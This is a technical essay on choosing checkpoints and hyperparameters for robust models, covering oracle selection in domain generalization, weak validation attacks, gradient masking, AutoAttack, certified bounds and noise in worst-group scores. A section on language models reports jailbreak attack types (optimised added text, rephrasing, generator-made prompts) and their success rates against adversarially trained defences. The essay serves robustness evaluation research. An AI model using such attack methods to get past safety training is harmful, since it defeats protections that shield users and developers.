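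Suppose model A is right on 70% of the tweets in every large group but on only five of ten in a tiny one. Model B is right on 62% in the large groups and on six of the ten. The oracle selects B, 60% to 50%, because B gets one more tweet right in the tiny group. In the test set, 20 tweets from the tiny group are merged with 100 from other small groups. If the accuracies stay the same and the other small groups behave like the large ones, A scores 66.7% on the merged group and B 61.7%, which makes A the more robust model by five points.

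With many groups, the lowest score is more likely to reflect bad luck. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with artificially added group biases, varies the number of groups through a parameter K in one experiment. At K = 8, tuning hyperparameters for plain accuracy gave slightly better worst-group test accuracy than tuning for worst-group accuracy. From K = 4 upwards, average accuracy over the three worst groups was a better selection criterion than accuracy on the single worst group.

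The oracle cannot measure a rare group's loss when the validation set contains no examples from that group. In a simulation in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026), a rare group made up 0.5% of the population and each validation set had 128 examples. The group was missing from 2,206 of 4,096 validation sets, and for those sets selection fell back on the overall loss.

The same simulations show that, even without noise, an oracle can change which of two treatments of the input features looks better. One treatment had the lower risk on the rare group when each used the settings that worked best for it on average, but the other had the lower risk when the experimenters used exact risk to pick the best model from each training run. A result for "the best selected model" may therefore not hold for someone who must fix the settings in advance.

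### How the selection rule changes the ranking of methods

Comparisons of whole training methods depend on selection in the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied models that train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then face a new one, such as sketches. The first version of their benchmark, DomainBed, covered seven image datasets and nine training methods, including group DRO with the domains as groups. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them in three ways:

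1. Training-domain validation pools held-out examples from all the training domains and takes the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training domain each time and testing on it. The setting with the highest mean accuracy then trains again on all the training domains.
3. The test-domain oracle takes the setting with the highest accuracy on a separate sample from the test domain.

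This oracle selects models using data from the test distribution, but not the final test examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one query per setting, 20 in all, and only for the last checkpoint, which ruled out early stopping. Under these restrictions, the oracle can do worse than an ordinary rule. On the Office-Home dataset, average-loss training reached 67.5% accuracy with training-domain validation and 67.1% with the oracle.

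The table gives test accuracy averaged over the seven datasets for five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD make the network's features similar across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
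| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL ranked first of the nine methods under training-domain validation, and MMD ranked first under the other two rules. IRM rose from eighth place to second with the oracle. Almost all of that rise came from Colored MNIST, a dataset of artificially coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label differs across domains. On that dataset, the oracle raised IRM from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised average-loss training only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would have ranked last under the oracle.

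Such reversals happen easily because the methods perform so similarly, and none beat average-loss training by more than a point under any selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a training method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that papers should label oracle results as such and limit the oracle's access.

Papers disagree on whether oracle results should count. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that an oracle favours methods with more hyperparameters, because they have more freedom to fit the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) would also count worst-group validation as an oracle for any method that claims to need no group labels. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends test-domain selection as more realistic, since few people would deploy a model without trying it on at least a little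 data from its new setting. That is a good reason to use test-domain selection before deploying a model, but it does not justify claiming that a method works without such data. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, uses both training-domain and oracle selection.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a rule meant to improve checkpoint selection without using data from the test domain. They trained 540 models with five methods, including group DRO, and saved 51 checkpoints of each. The rule picks the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities among those within half a point of the best validation accuracy. On the 360 runs not used to develop the rule, test-domain accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Without the accuracy requirement, selection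 by calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, chose the untrained network in about 95% of the Office-Home runs.

They also proved that no rule that uses only the training domains can always find the most accurate checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree about a single input, a new domain could contain only that input, with a label that makes either checkpoint right. Any useful rule must therefore assume something about how new domains resemble old ones.

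Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested scores that are closer to a minimax criterion. One gave equal weight to the mean and the minimum accuracy over left-out training domains. Compared with pooled validation, it lowered test-domain accuracy by 0.12 points on images and 0.34 on product reviews, but only the second difference was distinguishable from zero. Another score was the mean minus the standard deviation across domains. To evaluate it, Zaveri measured the test-domain accuracy of all 64 hyperparameter settings on each of eight tasks. On average, the best setting was 0.94 points more accurate than the one chosen by pooled validation and 1.16 points more accurate than the one chosen by this score.

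Zaveri then fixed a rule that applied the second score to the 16 settings with the best pooled accuracy, and tried it on 14 new test domains. The rule chose a setting with a better robustness score every time, but accuracy improved in only five domains. The mean change was +0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to +0.96.

Pooled validation thus came within a point of an oracle on those eight tasks, while selection by average error scored zero on BiasedSST. The choice of setting mattered on the eight tasks, where the best setting beat the median by 3 to 10 points, but pooled accuracy and test-domain accuracy ranked the settings similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.87. On BiasedSST, the shortcut that raises average accuracy also ruins accuracy on the worst group, so selecting by a worst-case score can help far more there.

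## What goes wrong when the validation attack is too weak?

Worst-group accuracy can be noisy, but computing it requires no search. When the adversary perturbs inputs, the validation score also depends on how well the attack searches. An image counts as an error only if the attack finds a perturbed version that the model misclassifies. A model can therefore get a low error either because few such perturbations exist or because the attack misses them.

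### The shortfall

Let T(θ) be a checkpoint's true worst-case error on the validation images and M(θ) the error that the attack finds. The shortfall is the difference:

s(θ) = T(θ) − M(θ)

The shortfall, T(θ) − M(θ), cannot be negative. If it is the same for every checkpoint, M ranks them exactly as T does. A shortfall that grows with the true error can also be harmless. For example, an attack that finds four fifths of each model's vulnerable images gives M(θ) = 0.8 T(θ), which preserves the order. The ranking can change when the shortfall is large for some models and small for others with similar true error.

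| | Error the attack finds | Shortfall | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30 points | 70% |
| Model B | 45% | 5 points | 50% |

Selection keeps A, which is truly 20 points worse. If the attack had missed only 5 points on A as well, A would have scored 65% and B would have won. In general, the worse of two models wins when its extra shortfall (here 25 points) exceeds its extra true error (20 points). This also limits the damage, because

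T(chosen) − T(best) ≤ s(chosen) − s(best)

So a validation attack need not find every harmful perturbation, as long as it misses about as many on each candidate.

An uneven shortfall matters more when the checkpoint with the lowest score is selected, because a large shortfall can make a bad checkpoint score best. Suppose that 49 of 50 checkpoints have true errors between 50% and 60% and a shortfall of 5 points, so they score between 45% and 55%. The last has a true error of 95% and a shortfall of 55 points, so it scores 40% and is selected. The average shortfall over all 50 is only 6 points, but the selected checkpoint's is 55. Trying more hyperparameter settings makes such a model more likely to appear. Training also favors such models, since one way to lower the loss under the training attack is to make that attack fail.

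### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest example comes from training against a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every colour value by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation, whereas seven-step PGD takes seven. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM and a limit of 8/255, then tested the classifiers using a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

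| Training attack | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two models at 0.00% had been fairly robust earlier in training. Within a couple of epochs, their robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero, even on the training images, while they went on resisting the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. (Robust overfitting is slower and affects only held-out images.)

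One suspected cause of the collapse is that one-step perturbations are too uniform. A one-step attack that starts at the original image changes each colour value by only −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network can learn to resist just those changes. For example, a network's loss along the attack direction might be 0.1 at the original image, 3.0 halfway to the limit and 0.1 again at the limit. The one-step attack would jump straight to the limit and find a loss of 0.1, while an attack with smaller steps would pass through the peak. Consistent with this explanation, PGD perturbations for a collapsed model contained more intermediate values than those for a healthy one.

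Validating on held-out images doesn't reveal the collapse if the validation attack is also FGSM, because the model has overfitted to the attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a run that collapsed around epoch 13, when FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images just as PGD-10 accuracy on the test images dropped. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) describes the same pattern in two methods, which collapsed around epochs 30 and 180. One-step validation would therefore tend to pick a checkpoint from after the collapse.

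Adding a few steps to the validation attack does not always help. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* measured one collapse every 100 batches. In a single interval, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%. Each step of that attack was 2/255, so it could move a colour value by at most 6/255 from its starting point. Selecting by ordinary accuracy or by the three-step attack would have favoured the collapsed model.

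Wong and colleagues' remedy takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, and they stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With 128 images and an accuracy near 45%, the standard error is about 4.4 points, which is too large for ranking healthy checkpoints but small enough for detecting a fall to zero. The check limits the damage, but the two models it rescued still ended up six to seven points below the one-step run that never collapsed.

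Even a weak attack may provide more information than its success rate alone. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), a two-step attack fooled the model only 16% of the time. But its perturbations became much smaller as the model collapsed, and this was enough to detect the collapse.

PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images is a much better safeguard, but it can also fail. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a collapsed checkpoint with validation accuracy of 43.2% under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack. In another run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% while test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. The paper attributes the second case to memorisation of the validation distribution, but the test also used more attack steps, so the weaker validation attack may explain part of the gap. Ordinary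 accuracy in that run was 92.6%, compared with 79% to 81% in healthy runs of nearly the same method. An unexplained jump in ordinary accuracy is therefore a good reason to run a stronger attack.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one cause of a more general problem called gradient masking. A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients to find small input changes that raise the loss. If those gradients are zero, random or misleading, the attack makes little progress even when harmful perturbations exist nearby.

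Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

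They also listed warning signs. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, and an attack without gradient access should not beat one with it. Random sampling should not find errors that a gradient-based search misses. Raising the perturbation limit should raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit. These checks help screen checkpoints, but passing them proves little. A model with catastrophic overfitting passes the first check, for example, because the many-step attack is still stronger. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not a conclusive test.

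Masking can occur even when the model's predictions stay the same. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten changes none of the predictions, so the true worst-case error stays the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other, 1 − p is about 0.018. If it is 40 higher, 1 − p is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow.

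*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. The model's gradients were zero almost everywhere, so PGD was ineffective, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. If both versions were candidates, selecting by PGD accuracy would favor the one with larger logits, even though they classify every image identically.

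### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such failures less likely without hand-tuning for each model. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of logit differences that does not change when all the logits are rescaled. The third is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the score is misleading only if several kinds of search miss adversarial examples that exist.

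They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten points. Because the original tests overstated robustness by very different amounts, rankings based on them are unreliable.

AutoAttack has since become the standard way to measure robustness empirically, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes. It still gives only a lower bound on the true error, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the main public leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, which can come from another attack.

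### Do cheap attacks still pick good models?

Researchers usually select checkpoints with PGD and run AutoAttack only at the end. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) did this for 21 training methods, most of them designed to be fast. On each dataset, all methods used the same network and training schedule. For each method, the benchmark kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out images. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy for five of the methods, averaged over three runs.

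| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.7 |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 4.6 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 14.1 |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 18.3 |
| Free-AT | 49.32% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 5.0 |

For 19 of the 21 methods, the gap is between 4 and about 7 points, which is uniform enough to preserve most of the ranking. LIET ranks first under PGD-10 and third under AutoAttack, half a point behind the leader. On the other two datasets, the PGD-10 winner is 0.3 and 1.0 points behind the AutoAttack winner. Choosing the top method by PGD-10 therefore loses at most 1 point on these three datasets.

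The two exceptions show how a weak validation attack could lead someone to choose a much less robust model. SSAT beats Free-AT by three points under PGD-10 but loses by six under AutoAttack. More PGD steps would not have revealed this, since PGD-50 lowers SSAT's accuracy by only one more point. ELLE's results also vary greatly between runs. Its means and standard deviations imply that PGD-10 accuracy was above 45% in all three runs, while AutoAttack accuracy was below 18% in at least one. Someone choosing among those runs by PGD-10 would have had little warning that AutoAttack accuracy could be so low.

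Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same model. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), an efficient form of plain PGD came within one point of AutoAttack in most of the ImageNet results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares a low-compute protocol with AutoAttack across several training setups. In two of them, robustness improved only under the low-compute protocol, but the differences were not statistically significant.

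Most of this evidence concerns finished models. Pan and Yao did not run AutoAttack on the checkpoints that PGD-10 rejected, so one of them may have been better than the one selected. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing the selected checkpoint with the last one under AutoAttack, but the last checkpoint is only one of hundreds of alternatives.

We don't need to run a strong attack on every checkpoint. As with newly trained adversaries, we can first test the checkpoint that currently scores best, and move on to another only if its score drops below the other's. This shortcut is safe only if the strong attack finds every error that the weaker one does.

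If selection and the final test use the same strong attack, a model that exploits a weakness in that attack would do well on both, even if the images differ, and its lack of robustness would stay hidden. Adding a different kind of attack to the final test is a partial safeguard.

### Language models and unfamiliar attacks

For language models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to give a harmful answer. Finding the worst prompt is harder than finding the worst small change to an image, because text is discrete and a request can take very different forms. Developers therefore train against one or two kinds of attack and hope the protection extends to others.

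*MixAT* (2025) compares defences on 40 harmful requests, including two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. One version was trained to resist attacks that add optimised text, and the other to resist attacks that rephrase the request.

| Attack success rate | Trained against added text | Trained against rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Added-text attack | 0% | 55% |
| Rephrasing attack | 65% | 2.5% |
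| At least one of seven tests | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Selecting with either attack alone would favour the model trained against it, by more than 50 points. The last row counts a request as a failure if any test succeeded on it, and there the two models are level. This score resembles the Minmax criterion but is stricter, since it takes the maximum separately for each request instead of once for the whole set. The paper's own method, which combines rephrasing with small perturbations of the model's internal representation of the text, reduced the figure to 15% on the same model. (The text also gives 12.5%, a difference of one request.)

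That estimate, too, depends on which attacks are in the set. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on 100 requests with a partly different set of attacks, including one whose prompts come from a separate text generator. Their own defence is distributional adversarial training (DAT). Continuous and latent adversarial training (CAT and LAT) perturb a model's internal representations. The table shows success rates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

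| Defence | Plain requests | Highest of three other attacks | Generator-based attack | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 0% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 1% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT, extended version | 1% | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 2% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Without the generator-based attack, MixAT looks best, with failures on at most 10% of requests across all the other attacks combined. When that attack is included, MixAT fails on 77% and DAT clearly does best. This is good evidence that the first four tests missed many failures of CAT, LAT and MixAT. It is weaker evidence that DAT is more robust in general, because the same generator had produced DAT's training prompts, although for a different set of requests. A version of DAT trained on those prompts without the internal perturbations failed on 23% of requests under the generator-based attack, but on 88% under one of the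 others. A fair comparison with DAT would need an attack unrelated to any of the training methods.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists three earlier projects that used latent adversarial training to improve defences against attack types left out of training. Protection can therefore extend to new attacks, but the success rate of familiar attacks does not measure how far it extends.

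Developers still need a score that is quick to compute for choosing checkpoints. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such scores predict the results of an ensemble of six attacks, which tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. The ensemble took about half an hour of computing time per request, while making the request once, without an attack, took about a second. These plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time except on very weak models, far below the ensemble's success rate. Yet across model families, their success rates ranked the models almost as the ensemble did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They also worked well for ranking versions of one model saved after different amounts of safety training, which is the closest case to checkpoint selection.

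This is a real example of a large shortfall that mostly preserves the order, but the order may not hold among the strongest candidates. Hu and colleagues found that plain requests succeeded 0% of the time against CAT, 1% against MixAT and 2% against DAT, while the combined attacks succeeded 88%, 77% and 36% of the time. Selection by plain requests would have picked CAT, the weakest of the three. A correlation across models ranging from undefended to well defended can be high even if the score cannot separate the best few, and selection depends on those few. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests need at least 50 prompts to rank models well, and they expect more robust models to need more. A larger sample would reduce the noise in these low success rates but would not reveal a weakness that plain requests never trigger.

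Hu and colleagues used low-compute proxies of this type to decide which models to test fully. They do not report full tests of the models they rejected, so their results cannot show whether any of those models was better than the ones they kept.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no harmful perturbation exists for a given image, whereas an attack searches for one. Images without such a proof count as errors, so the certified error is an upper bound on the true worst-case error, and a model cannot lower it just by making harmful perturbations harder to find.

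Worst-case accuracy can be calculated exactly for very small networks. Wong and colleagues did this for two classifiers of handwritten digits by turning each network into an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under attack and the FGSM-trained one had 97.53%. Their exact worst-case accuracies were 96.7% and 96.8%, less than one point lower in both cases, but the order of the two networks reversed by a trivial margin. The method was too slow for a limit of 0.3 or for networks for larger datasets.

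Larger networks require approximations, which may be loose. One simple method tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. Suppose a network computes u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, x), outputs u − v + 0.5, and is correct whenever the output is positive. Since u and v are always equal, the output is always 0.5 and no perturbation can cause an error. But if x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the method gives only a range of 0 to 1 for both u and v. It treats these ranges as independent, so its lower bound on the output is −0.5 and it cannot certify the network as safe.

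This slack can differ between models, as an attack's shortfall can. If model C has a true error of 50% and a certified error of 85%, and model D has 60% and 65%, selecting by certified error keeps D even though C has the lower true error. The rule then favours models that are easy to verify, especially if only some candidates were trained to have tight bounds. If the certified error is close to 100% for every checkpoint, it cannot rank them. In 2020, Wong and colleagues and Croce and Hein judged that provable defences did not yet match the empirical robustness of adversarial training.

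Choosing D at least ensures that the true error on those images is no higher than 65%, which no attack can establish. The two methods are also more informative together, because the true error must lie between the error an attack finds and the certified error. If an attack finds an error of 70% on one model and another model has a certified error of 65%, the second is more robust on those images. When the two models' ranges overlap, a stronger attack or a tighter certificate may still show which is more robust.

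## How does noise in small groups distort the choice?

With a known list of groups, the only error in a checkpoint's worst-case score is sampling error. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the validation set has n examples from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, this is 1.3 points with 1,000 examples and 3.5 points with 133.

The rare groups in the standard benchmarks are small enough for this noise to matter. *Stylized Meta-Album* reports that the smallest group has 831 images in all of Waterbirds and 1,749 in all of CelebA. These are presumably also the smallest groups in training, waterbirds on land and blond men. Training uses 56 of the waterbird images and 1,387 of the images of blond men, which leaves 775 and 362 for validation and testing together. If validation gets half of the 362, the standard error for blond men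 at 80% accuracy is 3.0 points.

Accuracy on the smallest group in Waterbirds would be a much noisier estimate if the validation set had the same group proportions as the training set. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) lists the four training groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. In those proportions, 1,000 validation images would include about 12 from the smallest group, waterbirds on land, and the standard error of that group's accuracy would be 11.5 points.

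### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Let L_g be the true loss on group g, and L̂_g the loss measured on validation data. Each measurement is right on average. The highest of them is not. It can never be lower than the measurement for the truly worst group, and it is sometimes higher, because another group had an unlucky sample. Therefore

E[max_g L̂_g] ≥ max_g L_g

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, and the maximum is one.

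To bound the bias, write Z_g for the error L̂_g − L_g. The measured maximum is at most the true maximum plus the largest error, so the bias is at most E[max_g Z_g]. Suppose there are K groups of n examples and each error is roughly normal with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single example. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ E[max_g Z_g]) ≤ E[exp(λ max_g Z_g)] ≤ Σ_g E[exp(λ Z_g)] = K exp(λ²σ²/2n)

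The first step is Jensen's inequality again, and the second replaces the largest of K positive numbers by their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2n log K)/σ gives

E[max_g L̂_g] − max_g L_g ≤ σ√(2 log K / n)

The bound holds even when the errors are not independent, but it is loose. For four groups it allows a bias of up to 1.67 standard errors, while the exact figure for four equally good, independent groups is 1.03. An appendix of *Stylized Meta-Album* treats the bound as the exact value and so overstates how far worst-group accuracy should fall as groups are added. The logarithm in the bound grows slowly, but dividing a fixed validation set into more groups also makes n smaller, which usually matters more.

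Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, simulated the effect for prediction sets, which are sets of labels calibrated to include the correct one 90% of the time. Their simulated method met this target on average in each of four groups. Yet the lowest of the four coverage rates averaged 84.2% with 13 calibration examples in each of the two minority groups, and 88.0% with 250. A reader who saw only the minimum would wrongly conclude that the method failed on some group.

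The bias can change the ranking of checkpoints because it varies between them. It is largest for a checkpoint that does about equally well on several groups, since any of them can have the unlucky sample. Suppose that all four groups have 133 examples. Checkpoint A has a true accuracy of 80% on each, while checkpoint B has 78% on one group and 95% on the other three. A's measured worst-group accuracy averages 76.4%. B's averages 78.0%, because its weak group almost always has the lowest score. On average, B looks 1.6 points better, although its true worst-group accuracy is two points lower.

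### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing among checkpoints introduces an error in the other direction. If S_t is the measured worst-case loss of checkpoint t, then

E[min_t S_t] ≤ min_t E[S_t]

because the checkpoint with the lowest score is partly a good one and partly a lucky one.

If 50 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% on the same group of 133 examples, and we assume for now that their errors are independent, the best score will be 7.8 points too high on average. This is because the largest of 50 independent normal errors averages 2.25 standard errors. Choosing the checkpoint with that score does no harm, since none of the others is better, but it would be wrong to report 88% as the model's accuracy.

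Noise harms the choice when the checkpoints differ in true accuracy. If one has a true accuracy of 84% and the other 49 have 80%, the better one gets the highest measured accuracy only about one time in seven, because at least one of the others usually scores higher by chance.

Real checkpoints have correlated errors in their measured accuracy, because they share the validation examples and checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same examples wrong. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the unshared part of each error has a standard deviation √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error, and only this part can change the winner. With ρ = 0.9, the expected luck of the winner falls from 7.8 to 2.5 points, and the checkpoint with 84% accuracy wins about nine times in ten.

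The noise in comparing two checkpoints on a group of n examples depends on d, the number of examples that exactly one of them gets right. If the checkpoints are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √d/n. With n = 133 and d = 10, this is 2.4 points. If two checkpoints with 80% accuracy made errors independently, d would be about 43 and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Models from different runs or with different hyperparameters probably disagree more than neighbouring checkpoints do, so a wide hyperparameter search is riskier than early stopping within one run.

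The two biases can offset each other. Suppose 50 independent checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 80% on all four groups, with 133 validation examples per group. Taking the worst group lowers each checkpoint's score, and taking the best checkpoint raises the winning score. The winning score averages about 81.5%, close to the true 80%, even though the choice was pure chance. A small gap between validation and test scores is therefore weak evidence that the selection worked.

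### How many examples does a weighted score rest on?

An adversary that reweights the data has no groups to count, but there is an equivalent of n. If example i has weight wᵢ and the losses are independent with variance σ², the weighted mean has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary mean of m examples has variance σ²/m. The two match when m equals the effective sample size

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Suppose the adversary puts equal weight on a share α of the n examples and none on the rest. Each of these αn examples has weight 1/α, so the weights sum to n and their squares sum to n/α. The effective sample size is then αn. For example, a CVaR score with α = 0.1 on 1,000 examples is an average over 100 of them.

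Uneven weights can reduce the effective sample size (n_eff) much further. One adversary described earlier gave a weight of 50 to 1% of the examples and about 0.5 to the others, and it passed the KL filter of Michel and colleagues. On 1,000 validation examples, its n_eff is about 40, not the 100 implied by the filter's "at least a tenth of the data". Reporting n_eff for the adversary that sets each checkpoint's maximum would take almost no extra work.

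Repeating examples does not help either. Octadion and colleagues resampled CelebA to get a calibration set with 7,095 images of blond men, but only 140 of those images were distinct. Weighting each distinct image by its number of repeats gives an effective sample size of about 137.

The formula assumes that the weights do not depend on luck in the same sample. An adversary that chooses them by looking at the validation losses adds a bias of its own. For CVaR, this bias makes the model look better than it is, unlike the bias of the worst group. CVaR equals the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of

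t + E[max(ℓ − t, 0)]/α

and the minimum of noisy averages is too low on average. Intuitively, a small sample often misses the rarest and worst examples.

### How much of a measured gain is luck?

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated the luck directly. They were choosing instructions for a language model, not checkpoints, but the statistical problem is the same. Each benchmark asks for a yes-or-no classification, and the score is the lowest balanced accuracy of any group, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. They compared a starting prompt with 20 to 36 alternatives, and worked out how large a gain the best alternative would show if none were truly better:

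1. Draw a new sample of the test examples with replacement, and use it for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this sample, and subtract the gain it had on the original data. What is left is noise.
3. Record the largest of these values.
4. Repeat 4,000 times and take the mean.

Since all prompts share the resampled examples, the procedure accounts for the correlation between them.

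| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best gain in worst group | Gain expected from luck | Chance of a gain this large from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (8 identities) | 36 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 74% |
| MultiNLI (10 genres) | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 1.4% |
| Multilingual toxicity (6 languages) | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 13% |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly more than luck. On CivilComments, a paper that reported the best of 36 prompts would have shown a smaller improvement than chance produces on average. Chance had this much effect even though each group had about 400 test examples on CivilComments and 500 on the other two datasets.

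The worst group on CivilComments also remained the worst in fewer than half of the resamples, compared with about nine in ten on the other benchmarks. For the same number of prompts, the gain expected from luck was about twice as high as on MultiNLI, although the confidence intervals were only a quarter wider. Marchenko and Somov attribute this to weaker correlation between the prompts' scores. When prompts have different worst groups, their scores are computed from different examples, so less of the noise cancels.

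Another experiment isolated the effect of the number of groups by randomly dividing the same MultiNLI examples, with the same predictions, into more and more groups. The average size of the prompts' effects stayed the same, but the intervals widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. Of the 22 prompts written by optimisers, 17 were significantly better than the starting prompt with one group, but none were with ten random groups. Dividing the data more finely can therefore produce a null result even when the improvement is real.

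### When is worst-group accuracy the wrong criterion?

Average accuracy has little noise because it uses every validation example, but it may rank the checkpoints in the wrong order for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy measures the minimax objective directly, but it is noisier because it uses few examples. Which error is larger depends on the amount of data.

Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, compared tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss on an artificial problem in which the two criteria conflict. The model predicts a number from one input, and the groups are overlapping intervals of that input. Improving the prediction for one large group lowers the total loss but can raise the loss on the smallest group. They tuned four learning methods by each criterion and ran each comparison 20 times.

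With 26,000 training points, tuning by either total loss or worst-group loss improved the loss used for tuning. For one method, Sleeping Expert, tuning by worst-group loss lowered that loss only slightly and raised the total loss substantially. With 260 points, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable, and for Sleeping Expert it could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss did. Sleeping Expert picks its predictor at random, which adds noise to an already noisy criterion, so this reversal may be less common with other methods. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan recommend tuning for the target metric when validation data are plentiful and for the total loss when they are scarce.

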